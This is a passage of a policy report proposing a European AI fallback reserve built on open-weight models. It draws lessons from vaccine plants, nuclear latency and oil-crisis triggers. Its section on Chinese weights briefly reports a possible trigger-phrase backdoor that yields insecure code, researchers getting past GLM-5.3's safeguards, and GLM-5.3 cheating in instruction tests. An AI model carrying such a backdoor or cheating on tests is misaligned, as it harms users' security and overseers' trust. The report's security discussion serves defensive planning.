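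### Reserved vaccine plants

A government can also pay a private company to keep capacity ready, as the United States did during the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2020 it gave the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to support production of the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines at the company's Bayview plant in Baltimore. The contract required Emergent to keep the reserved capacity "in a state of readiness".

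Emergent's plant was not ready. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) reports that a month before the contract, US inspectors had found that employees lacked training for their particular tasks. According to Emergent's own reports that summer, most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine was contaminated with AstraZeneca's, because staff had not decontaminated themselves or disposed of waste properly.

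By August 2022 the number of wasted doses had reached 525 million, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Regulators released another 180 million or so, which means only around one dose in four was usable. The government paid Emergent $330 million before ending the contract.

Peter Marks, the regulator responsible for vaccines, admitted that his agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's manufacturing experience would be enough. Army officials likewise recommended General Dynamics for Mesquite partly because it had made shell bodies for 20 years at a plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. But neither the Mesquite plant nor Emergent's Bayview plant had made its new product in quantity. A government that wants to know whether its reserve works should therefore look at what the particular plant and its staff have produced recently.

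The European Union's version, EU FAB, relies on companies that already make vaccines, including Pfizer. They reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year and must train staff, keep their plants up to date and monitor their supply chains, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). In an emergency, the European Commission can buy vaccines and activate the network. The tender had a budget of €160 million a year (HaDEA, 2022), or about 50 cents per reserved dose.

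These duties look much like the ones Emergent failed to meet. EU FAB is protected more by its members' routine vaccine production and the spread of its capacity than by these duties. The capacity covers four countries and three types of vaccine, so one badly run plant could not ruin all of it. But the network has not yet faced a pandemic.

### Nuclear latency

To make a nuclear weapon, a country has to obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), build it into a bomb and fit the bomb to a missile or aircraft. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest step. A country has nuclear latency if it has the technology to make a weapon but has not done so.

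Japan is the standard example of nuclear latency. It has a large nuclear power industry, a uranium enrichment plant and about 44 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Most of the plutonium is in Britain and France, but the eight or nine tonnes in Japan would in principle be enough for about a thousand bombs. Journalists sometimes write that Japan is a screwdriver's turn away from having a bomb. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, calls this a bit of an exaggeration, but he quotes a former Japanese defence minister who described the country's capability as a "tacit nuclear deterrent".

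Fuhrmann sets out three ways in which a country without a bomb can use its latency to deter others:

- It can threaten to build one if somebody attacks it. A Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, did this publicly in 1977, as *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the same book, recounts.
- It can threaten to build one and then use it, so that the punishment follows the attack by days or months.
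- It can be so close to a bomb that rivals suspect it already has one.

All of these are weaker than having an arsenal. An attacker may hope to escape punishment before the bomb is ready, or may doubt that the country would accept the cost and isolation of building it. A rival may also strike early to stop the country from building a bomb. Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to work only when a country has a working plant for making fissile material, the stakes are high, and it can convince others that it is not racing to build a weapon.

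Fuhrmann tested this by comparing how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. When one rival gained the ability to make fissile material but showed restraint, the two countries' foreign policies became 8 to 12 percent more alike for at least six years. When it was racing for a weapon, they became 10 to 32 percent less alike. Votes are an indirect measure of influence, though, and a country may show restraint because it is getting on better with its rival. He also found that restrained latent countries had fewer international crises, while those racing for a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

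In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe reaches a compatible conclusion about using latency to win concessions. A country that wants concessions for not building a bomb must convince others that it could build one and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. With too little technology the threat is empty, and with too much the promise is hard to believe. Volpe finds that leverage is greatest in between, around the point at which a country becomes able to produce fissile material.

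Iran shows what can happen beyond that point. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted that attacking Iran would be foolhardy once it had mastered the production of nuclear fuel. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium far beyond what its power reactor needed, and that June Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

### The AI latency proposal

Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to have the AI equivalent of Japan's position. They consider full sovereignty unaffordable, citing an estimate that a European digital stack would cost $300 billion and take a decade. The economist Luis Garicano and others recommend concentrating on using AI well, wherever it comes from. Ward-Jackson and McBride think this makes economic sense but would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on in a crisis.

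They propose starting with a coalition of willing countries, because waiting for all of Europe to agree could take too long. Each member would need some national capacity to work with open-source AI, such as a laboratory or a strong company. For France, they suggest the model developer Mistral, and for Germany, the Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining software. Britain could expand its AI Security Institute or its Incubator for AI, a government team.

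The coalition's strategy would have five elements:

1. A permanent laboratory would adapt leading open-weight models, including by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. The example they give is Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which builds on the American Llama and Chinese Qwen models.
2. Members would invest in important datasets and shared compute on their own soil.
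3. They would train people for every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing and running models.
4. Governments would buy some open-source AI and routinely switch between providers, so that they could also do it in a crisis.
5. Members would agree in advance on what activates the reserve, with something like NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all.

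Ward-Jackson and McBride stress that none of this would sit idle, because the same engineers would adapt models for European companies and ministries in normal times. This is the equivalent of low-rate arms production, which keeps staff in practice and reveals faults early. Routine switching is probably the element that the earlier cases support best. A tax office that changes models every year would learn which of its programs break, whereas a contract that only promises readiness could fail as Emergent's did.

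The choice of national institutions is less convincing. Mistral trains models, but the Sovereign Tech Agency maintains software and the AI Security Institute tests models that others have built. The last two have relevant staff, as Coventry's carmakers did, but might find the new work less like their existing work than it looks.

The proposal also covers two different tasks. Deploying a downloaded model is close to drawing on a stockpile, while training a full-scale general-purpose model after a cut-off, which Ward-Jackson and McBride also mention, is more like building an aircraft factory after a war has started.

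### How far the comparisons hold

An AI reserve becomes outdated more like the military aircraft of the 1930s than like shells. A shell made twenty years ago still fits a modern howitzer, while a stored model falls behind within months. Hornby writes that every aircraft type the British industry was making in 1936 was out of date before the war began. The factories kept their value because they could change products. One at Speke, near Liverpool, was planned for the Blenheim light bomber but, after several extensions, built the much larger Halifax. This supports spending more on people who can adapt the current open-weight model than on a collection of old models.

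But another company had designed the Halifax. Rolls-Royce complained that shadow factories depended entirely on the parent aircraft company for creative work. Rolls-Royce had a commercial interest in saying so, but a laboratory that only adapts open-weight models would depend on their developers in the same way. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the laboratory could keep running its last version and improve it somewhat, but it would fall behind the frontier.

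Factories have to make shells and aircraft one by one, but if a laboratory in Paris adapts a model for hospitals, a laboratory in Lisbon can have a copy the same day. Running the model still takes compute. Suppose, hypothetically, that a coalition needs 10,000 chips to replace its hosted services and has only 2,000. Four-fifths of requests would go unanswered. More copies of the weights would not help, just as the US Army cannot fill shells without metal bodies. Sharing compute would help if one member had an outage, but much less if a US order cut off every member, because they would all need the machines at the same time.

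The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker. Scholars distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt an attacker, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. Nuclear latency works mainly by punishment. A substitute AI model works by denial, and harms no one in the United States except companies that lose customers. In the bargaining model, having a substitute reduces *L*, the target's loss from a cut-off, so the sender has less to gain from a threat.

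This makes an AI fallback less powerful than a latent bomb but more believable. A rival may doubt that Japan would build a bomb, because doing so would bring sanctions and isolation, but nobody would doubt that a country that lost its usual AI would switch to a substitute. The fallback is also useful when there is no one to deter. In June 2026 Washington was not trying to coerce its allies, so no threat from them would have prevented the shutdown, but a tested substitute would still have kept their hospitals and ministries working.

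Speed matters in both cases. A latent nuclear country deters less if it would need a year to build a bomb. In the earlier example, a country that could switch models in five days instead of three weeks could refuse a demand even if the cut-off was certain.

A fallback is also less likely than nuclear latency to provoke a preventive response, because it doesn't threaten anyone's cities. But Leicht expects Washington to pressure allies that try to build a rival frontier model. A coalition that openly aims for a good-enough substitute is closer to Japan's nuclear position than to Iran's, and gives the United States less reason to act early.

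Fuhrmann's condition about fissile material is harder to meet for AI. Japan already holds fissile material, the input to a nuclear weapon that takes longest to get. The equivalent input for AI is compute, and Washington could block exports of new chips to Europe at the same time as it cut off the models. A coalition that planned to train a large model in a crisis could therefore count only on the chips it had already installed.

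## What an AI fallback consists of and how fast it could work

The parts of an AI fallback take very different amounts of time to set up. A ministry that loses its usual model can send its requests to another provider within hours. It can run an open-weight model on machines in its own country within days, and its staff can adapt that model to their most important tasks over the following weeks. Training a new model takes many months.

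| Time | What happens | Preparation | Bottleneck | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Requests go to another provider | A second contract, switching software, tested prompts | Spare capacity at the other provider | Help when one order covers both providers |
| Days | An open-weight model runs on domestic machines | Stored weights, installed chips, trained operators | Chips | Match the newest frontier models |
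| Weeks | Staff adapt the model to essential tasks | Examples and tests from each service | Experts who can judge the answers | Add much general ability |
| Many months | A laboratory trains a new model | An experienced team, data, a large cluster | Chips and staff | Help in a short cut-off |

Training a new model would have taken far longer than the June 2026 shutdown, which lasted eighteen days. Training matters more if a cut-off lasts for years or if developers stop publishing good open weights.

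### Hours: sending requests elsewhere

Changing models can be technically trivial, because many providers accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced for its own models. On 23 October 2026, the day the Beijing company Moonshot put its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale, Willison (2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) used a general-purpose command to request a drawing from it. He gave the command Moonshot's address, an account key and the model's name.

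A hospital may have dozens of programs that call a model, and changing the address in each one would be slow. It can instead install a gateway, a layer of software between the programs and the models. The programs send all their requests to the gateway, which holds the addresses and keys of several models and forwards each request to the one the hospital has chosen. If that model stops responding, the gateway tries the next on its list. A second American provider is a good backup for a technical failure, but the list also needs a company elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, or a model that the country runs itself, in case the US government orders American providers to cut off service.

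Some gateways are foreign hosted services. OpenRouter, for example, is a popular American gateway that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A US order could stop OpenRouter as easily as it could stop a model. Free gateway software that runs on the hospital's own machines avoids this problem.

The other provider also needs spare chips. If every European ministry switched to Mistral on the same evening, many would probably wait a long time for answers. A contract can reserve capacity, but the provider then has to keep chips idle or agree to drop other customers in an emergency, and it will charge for either.

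Staff also have to test beforehand whether the substitute can do the work. For each task, they can store the instructions that work best with each model, along with past cases and expert-approved answers. They rerun the tests whenever a model changes. Suppose a substitute summarises 200 old patient records without a serious error. Under the "rule of three", a statistical rule of thumb, its true rate of serious errors is below 3/200, or 1.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month could still get up to 150 with serious errors, so doctors would have to keep checking the summaries.

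Rehearsals reveal problems that such tests miss. A tax office could send one request in twenty to the substitute all year, and send it every request for one afternoon each quarter. This would show whether the second account still works, whether the substitute can handle the full load and whether anyone on duty knows how to switch.

### Why a replacement model can fail

A replacement model may do the old one's work well. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, Bochinski (2026) reports using Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, alongside Claude for ordinary coding and being unable to tell them apart. This is one developer's impression, and every AI company tests its models heavily on coding.

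The hospital's patient notes may turn out differently. The hospital's software might expect a list of medicines in a fixed format and reject an answer that begins with a polite sentence. Its instructions probably also contain many small corrections for the old model's habits, and these corrections may confuse the new one. Software developers will notice a rejected answer quickly, but a summary that leaves something out causes no error message. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through about a million tokens (words or parts of words). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. A doctor who gives the substitute a patient's whole history could get a fluent summary that omits an allergy.

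The difference is smaller on ordinary professional work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a benchmark of such work. A lead of that size means graders would prefer Fable's answer to Kimi's about 63 percent of the time.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, supports this view: open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well it will handle a ministry's own files.

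A substitute may also follow instructions less reliably. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model, violated instructions in some of the security company Irregular's tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This matters most for agents that can change records. A tax office that switches models could limit the new one to drafting changes for a few weeks before allowing it to make them.

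### Days: running open weights at home

A government can get the weights quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At half a byte each, they total 1.5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about three and a half hours. Storing a copy offline in advance avoids that delay and the need to rely on Hugging Face, an American company, during a dispute with Washington.

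Running the model is harder, because its weights have to fit into the chips' memory. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least three of these servers. Smaller models need less hardware but perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match a given frontier model's performance within about a year.

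The number of chips needed to serve many people depends mainly on how much text they send and receive:

chips = users × tokens per user per day × peak factor ÷ (tokens per second per server × 86,400) × chips per server

A day has 86,400 seconds. The peak factor allows for people using the system at the same time. Office staff do a day's work in about eight of the 24 hours, which gives a factor of 3.

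Portugal's public sector employs roughly 750,000 people. If 500,000 of them used AI, at 200,000 tokens a day each, including the documents the model reads, they would need 100 billion tokens a day. The machines would need capacity for 300 billion.

DeepSeek has published data that give the remaining number, tokens per second per server. On one day in February 2025, its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of about 227 eight-chip servers. That is roughly 39,600 tokens per second per server. But 342 billion of those tokens were text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored, which takes little computation to reuse. Without them, the rate is about 22,200.

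DeepSeek's engineers had tuned their software for one model and for hundreds of servers working together. A government team would probably do worse, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than four times as many parameters as the models DeepSeek was running. A cautious planner might therefore assume 10,000.

| Tokens per second per server | Basis | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,600 | DeepSeek's average, all tokens | 88 | About 700 |
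| 22,200 | DeepSeek's average without reused text | 157 | About 1,260 |
| 10,000 | Cautious assumption | 348 | About 2,800 |

Portugal's own supercomputer, Deucalion, has 132 AI chips of an older type, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for a fallback. Portugal is also a partner in MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which has 4,480 newer chips. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448, of which a fallback would take between an eighth and a half. Scientists already use all three machines and would have to stop or delay their work.

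Demand could also be much higher if staff hand whole tasks to AI agents. At 2 million tokens a day each, they would need 7,000 to 28,000 chips. A government that can't afford that many would have to choose whom to serve. Covering only 50,000 people in essential services, at the original 200,000 tokens a day each, would take 70 to 280 chips, which even a small country could buy.

A country has to buy the computers for its fallback in advance, since a US order could block new chips and rented American servers along with the models. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) suggests that Australia should require technology companies to reserve a share of their new data centres for Australian use. This would help in a dispute with Washington only if Australian staff could run the machines without the owner's cooperation.

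The staff also need practice. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers got open models into everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 percent of respondents complained about the performance of open models, while 27 percent complained about infrastructure costs and 23 percent about complex deployment. If a country waits until a cut-off to run its first large model, it might need weeks to do what a practised team does in days.

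### How far behind the substitute would be

The capability gap is how far a substitute is behind the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it in days by looking back from an open model's score to the first publicly available closed model that reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

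The gap had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the gap a country would face depends partly on when the cut-off happens. Epoch AI calculated in May that the average since January had been four months. The difference in scores was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

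The gap is wider in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has grown again.

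If frontier cyber capabilities double every four months, as the institute estimates, a model six or seven months behind is roughly a third as capable as the leading models. Such a model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

The hospital, by contrast, was happy with the frontier models of three months ago. The argument that second-best models are pointless is therefore more convincing for cyber defence than for most public services.

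### Why the gap could grow

Open-weight developers improve their models partly through distillation, which means training on the answers of closed models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of sending Claude 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Providers are trying to block distillation. They could also sell their best models only to approved customers, as Anthropic first did with Mythos, which would leave open-weight developers with much less to learn from. Outsiders don't know how much of these developers' progress comes from distillation, so it is hard to predict how far the developers would fall behind without it.

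Even a moderate slowdown in open-model progress would steadily widen the gap with the frontier. If open models were four months behind and then made only nine months' worth of frontier progress each year, they would be ten months behind after two years. The fallback would then be much less useful for demanding work.

Closed developers may also pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, as Lambert expects in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). A company that releases its weights sees little of how people use the copies. Raschka adds that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he tracks before any public model did, in which case the real gap is larger than the public one.

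The gap between open and closed models has stayed small so far, although Lambert had expected the closed companies' much larger computing budgets to widen it. A planner can reasonably assume that open models are three to seven months behind now, but should measure the gap again every few months on the country's own tasks.

### Weeks: adapting the model

Once an open-weight model is running, staff can improve it for particular tasks by rewriting its instructions, connecting it to a ministry's documents or fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. These steps take far fewer chips than training a model from scratch.

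Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme makes models for the languages of Southeast Asia. In 2023 it trained small ones from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Later versions adapted Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. For the Qwen version, engineers trained a 32-billion-parameter model further on more than 100 billion tokens of regional text. It ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on the programme's own tests of Southeast Asian languages. The programme's most reusable parts are probably its texts, tests and staff, which it keeps each time it changes the underlying model.

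Adaptation improves specific skills, such as a model's Malay or its handling of tax forms, much more than general ability. It also requires people who know the right answers. If a doctor takes five minutes to judge a summary, 500 summaries take about 42 hours, and during a cut-off the same doctors would be busy doing the AI's former work by hand. A hospital would do better to collect and mark its examples before any cut-off.

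The old model's approved answers would make convenient training examples. But providers generally forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models, and it may be unclear whether a hospital's fine-tuned model counts as one. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a flagship programme to distil capable models, which could face the same restriction if those models were closed. Many open-weight licences allow training on a model's output, so a laboratory could use a large open model to train a smaller one that runs on fewer chips.

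### Months: training a new model

Switzerland released Apertus in September 2025. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes it as a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the national supercomputer with text in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers published the training data and code along with the weights, which hardly any other developer does. The wider programme began in December 2023, 21 months before the release. The main training run took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips, equivalent to roughly two months of uninterrupted training on all of them. On general knowledge tests, Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model released 14 months earlier.

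A country that only wanted a working substitute could therefore have downloaded an equally good one a year earlier. Apertus also gave Switzerland a team that has trained a large model, and training data that anyone can inspect. Training a similar model during a crisis would take chips away from the emergency service. It would need six million chip-hours, which would occupy all 2,800 chips in the cautious estimate for three months.

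Experienced companies can work faster. In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national models with at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign ones, and the teams presented their first models about five months later. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage passed the first evaluation in January 2026. The internet company Naver did not, because its model's component for reading images used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule that teams had to train their models independently. That rule makes sense for a programme meant to build Korean skills, but it is a poor test of a fallback, because a component Naver has already downloaded would keep working whatever Beijing or Washington did.

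Mistral comes closer than any other European company to providing all four parts of a fallback. It sells hosted access from Europe, publishes weights, adapts models for customers and trains new ones. It trained Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model released with open weights in December 2025, from scratch on about 3,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces ministry, signed the same month, also covers the atomic energy commission and the navy's hydrographic office, according to The Strategist. But the company still needs American chips for its next model, and it has far fewer of them than the largest American developers.

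### What could go wrong with Chinese weights

A government preparing for a dispute with the United States may have to rely on a Chinese model, because the best substitute is currently Chinese. Downloaded weights are only numbers and do not send data to their developer, and a government can run them on machines disconnected from the internet. It should still inspect the software that comes with the weights and be careful about letting an agent use the internet.

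Hidden flaws are harder to rule out. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19 percent of ordinary tests. When the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of the model's political training than deliberate sabotage. Someone could also deliberately plant a flaw that makes a model write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers are unlikely to find such a flaw unless they try that phrase. A second model from another developer can check the first one's code, and a ministry can limit what either model may change.

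Chinese models also tend to have weak safeguards against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the nonprofit SaferAI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A cyber defence agency may prefer a model that doesn't refuse its requests, but a government that offers the model to the public would need to add its own filters.

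### Controls from Beijing and Washington

Beijing might also stop the supply of new weights. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) points out that the draft targets the strongest models, which are the ones a country would want for a fallback. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them through a website or app. A hospital in Lisbon could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model that runs in China, though Beijing could have it switched off. To run its own copy, the hospital might need Chinese approval.

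The draft makes a large exception for open-weight models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports simplified licensing for new open-source exports. 凤凰网's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), written by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, describes these licences as automatic and almost immediate. It also reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and released models under the interim rules. Models trained on the most sensitive national data would be banned from export.

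Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not stop the most important release of the autumn. But even if licences are automatic, the office that issues them could later start refusing them. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Whatever the final rules say, a country that has downloaded the weights risks losing only later versions.

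Washington could act against the same models, a risk that the University of Surrey has raised. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. If it later imposed one, American cloud companies would probably have to stop hosting these models, and European firms that sell to the US government might have to stop using them.

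A country can protect itself by also keeping an open-weight model from somewhere else. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, by Raschka's measure. That is 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the US government would find it hard to object to an American model as a Chinese security risk.

### Frontier models on local machines

A government can avoid much of the capability gap if an American provider installs a closed model in a data centre that the government controls. The University of Surrey's experts recommend deploying frontier AI locally to protect against a foreign kill switch. Google has sold its Gemini models since 2025 on servers that never need to connect to the internet, and NATO's communications agency ordered a disconnected Google system in November 2025. Google protects the model with encryption that also covers the chips'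 memory, so customers can use the model but cannot copy its weights to other machines.

Nobody can remotely switch off an AI system that has no outside connection, but it might stop by itself if its software checks an expiry date. A buyer could test for this by disconnecting a trial machine and moving its clock forward by a year. The contract should allow continued use after an export order ends the provider's support, since a cautious hospital might otherwise switch off a model that still works. Local staff need to be able to run and repair the machines, because the provider's engineers may have to leave.

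The US government could easily stop updates to a model hosted in a local data centre. Sending weights to another country is much more clearly an export than answering requests from abroad, so the government could have a stronger legal case for blocking a new version than it had for the June shutdown.

The installed model would then fall behind newer ones. If it was fully up to date when updates stopped, and open-weight models stay three to four months behind the frontier, one of them would match it about three to four months later. In cyber defence this would take six or seven months. After that, the country would do better to run the open-weight model on the same chips, if the provider's contract and software allowed this.

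## Thresholds for switching to the fallback

A practised team can have an open-weight model running on domestic machines within days of a cut-off, but someone has to tell the team to start. An activation threshold is the condition, agreed in advance, under which a government switches to its fallback or starts expanding it. Without one, ministers have to argue during the crisis about when to act.

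Switching to the fallback is disruptive. A country that runs its fallback on a scientific supercomputer has to interrupt the scientists' work. Hospitals have to check the new model's summaries more closely, and everyone has to switch back when access returns. If the provider restores service the next morning, the disruption will have been unnecessary. Ministers therefore have a good reason to wait another day, and the same reason may still apply after three weeks of waiting.

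Governments that share a reserve would also disagree about when to switch to it, because a cut-off rarely hurts them equally. France, with Mistral and its own military models, might stay out of a dispute that shut down half of Portugal's tax office. The country imposing the cut-off could widen the split by exempting governments it favours. Ward-Jackson and McBride warn that unless countries have already agreed on what counts as a crisis, they risk paralysis when they most need a quick substitute.

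A sender can also tighten restrictions in steps too small to provoke a reply. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). European customers might get new models two weeks late, then a month late, then two months late, and no single step would seem to justify stopping the scientists' work. The slowdowns of Gupta's soft kill switch would be even harder to notice. A rule based on the total loss since a fixed date would catch both.

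### Measuring a loss of access

Ward-Jackson and McBride give three examples of triggers: sudden export restrictions, regulatory divergence, and disrupted access that affects critical sectors. The first two are causes of a loss and don't indicate much about its size. The June order was a sudden export restriction, but most customers had a substitute the same evening. Regulatory divergence could include cases like Meta's in July 2024, when the company said it would withhold a new model from the European Union because of the region's unpredictable regulation. A government can end that kind of loss by changing its own rules, and it has little need to activate a reserve unless the delay starts to do damage.

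Four measurements would cover most of what these triggers are meant to catch.

**Share of essential services affected.** The government lists its essential services and counts those that have stopped or slowed badly. It should weight each service by the number of people who depend on it, or parking permits will count as much as ambulance dispatch.

The count of **days without a substitute** starts when a service has lost its usual model and its tested replacement has also failed. Counting from the day of the cut-off would exaggerate the problem whenever an older model still works.

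A threshold based on **months of delay behind US users** has to compare similar users. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Most American hospitals also had to wait, so a hospital in Lisbon was not behind a typical one in Ohio.

**An explicit demand tied to access** from a foreign government is a yes-or-no threshold, though a demand made by telephone may be hard to prove. The demand does not itself damage services, but it makes a long cut-off more likely, so it is a good reason to call in staff and test the reserve.

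Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which would commit members to help one another but would not set a threshold for acting. Article 5 does not specify how large an attack must be, and it lets each member choose the action it considers necessary. NATO has invoked it once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies agreed in principle the next day and confirmed the decision on 2 October, after the United States had shown them that the attack came from abroad. If an AI coalition had taken that long to respond to the June shutdown, the shutdown would have ended before the coalition confirmed its decision.

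### The 7 percent oil trigger

Oil-importing countries have tried a numerical rule for deciding when to respond to a supply disruption. In the crisis of 1973–74, they could respond together only through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where any member could block a decision. They therefore left the first step in applying the rule to the staff of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which they founded in 1974.

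If IEA members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7 percent of their normal consumption, the agency's secretariat issues a finding. Every member then has to cut its consumption by 7 percent and share the available oil with the others. At a 12 percent loss, the required cut rises to 10 percent. A country that is hit alone absorbs the first 7 percent of the loss, and the other members make up the rest.

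Activation goes ahead unless governments vote to block it. According to the IEA's official history, a blocking vote takes about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60 percent of the votes. At the end of 1994, neither the United States nor the European Union's members together had enough votes to block activation alone. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the IEA's founding treaty (copy on the Latvian law portal Likumi.lv), gives each committee 48 hours for each of its steps and governments another 15 days to act. According to the official history, the process takes 24 days in the worst case.

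Under a 1980 letter from the IEA's director, supply losses count if they result from war, major natural disasters, or exporters cutting supplies for political or economic reasons. Strikes, ordinary operating problems and shortages that should soon end do not count. An AI rule could copy most of this. It would ignore a 15-hour fault at an Amazon data centre, and it would treat deliberate and accidental cut-offs alike if both looked likely to last.

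The trigger has worked less well than its design suggests. Members did not activate the sharing system in the crisis of 1979–81 or in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, when they improvised a release of stocks instead. In the first crisis, the Iranian revolution cut world oil supply by only about 4 percent, but the price more than doubled within a year, so a threshold based on volume missed much of the damage.

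Members have since come to decide case by case how to respond to each crisis. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes how the secretariat estimates the lost supply, then looks at commercial stocks and the spare production available at short notice. The latest decision came after war began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, according to JPT's *IEA vows oil release to ease pressure from Middle East conflict*. Eleven days later, members agreed on a joint release, the sixth in the agency's history and by far the largest. By 15 March they had committed about 412 million barrels (IEA, 2026). By April, world oil supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day, or about 12 percent, according to IEA figures in Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*.

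Eleven days is well inside the treaty's 24-day limit, so deciding case by case can be fast. But agreement is easier for oil, because a shortage anywhere raises the price for every importer. A US order might affect Portugal but not Japan, which would then have little reason to hurry. A coalition for AI therefore has a greater need for the treaty's default, under which activation goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

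The oil rule's baseline would work badly for AI because gradual cuts would lower it. The IEA compares supplies with consumption over a recent year, and it holds that year fixed only while emergency measures are in force. If a country lost 6 percent of its supplies every year for three years, no single year's loss would reach the 7 percent threshold, but the total would be about 17 percent. A rule for AI needs a baseline that the country restricting supply can't lower this way, such as the access similar US users have on the same day.

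### The three gas-crisis levels

The European Union's gas rules have no fixed percentage. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017) distinguishes three crisis levels by how well the market is coping:

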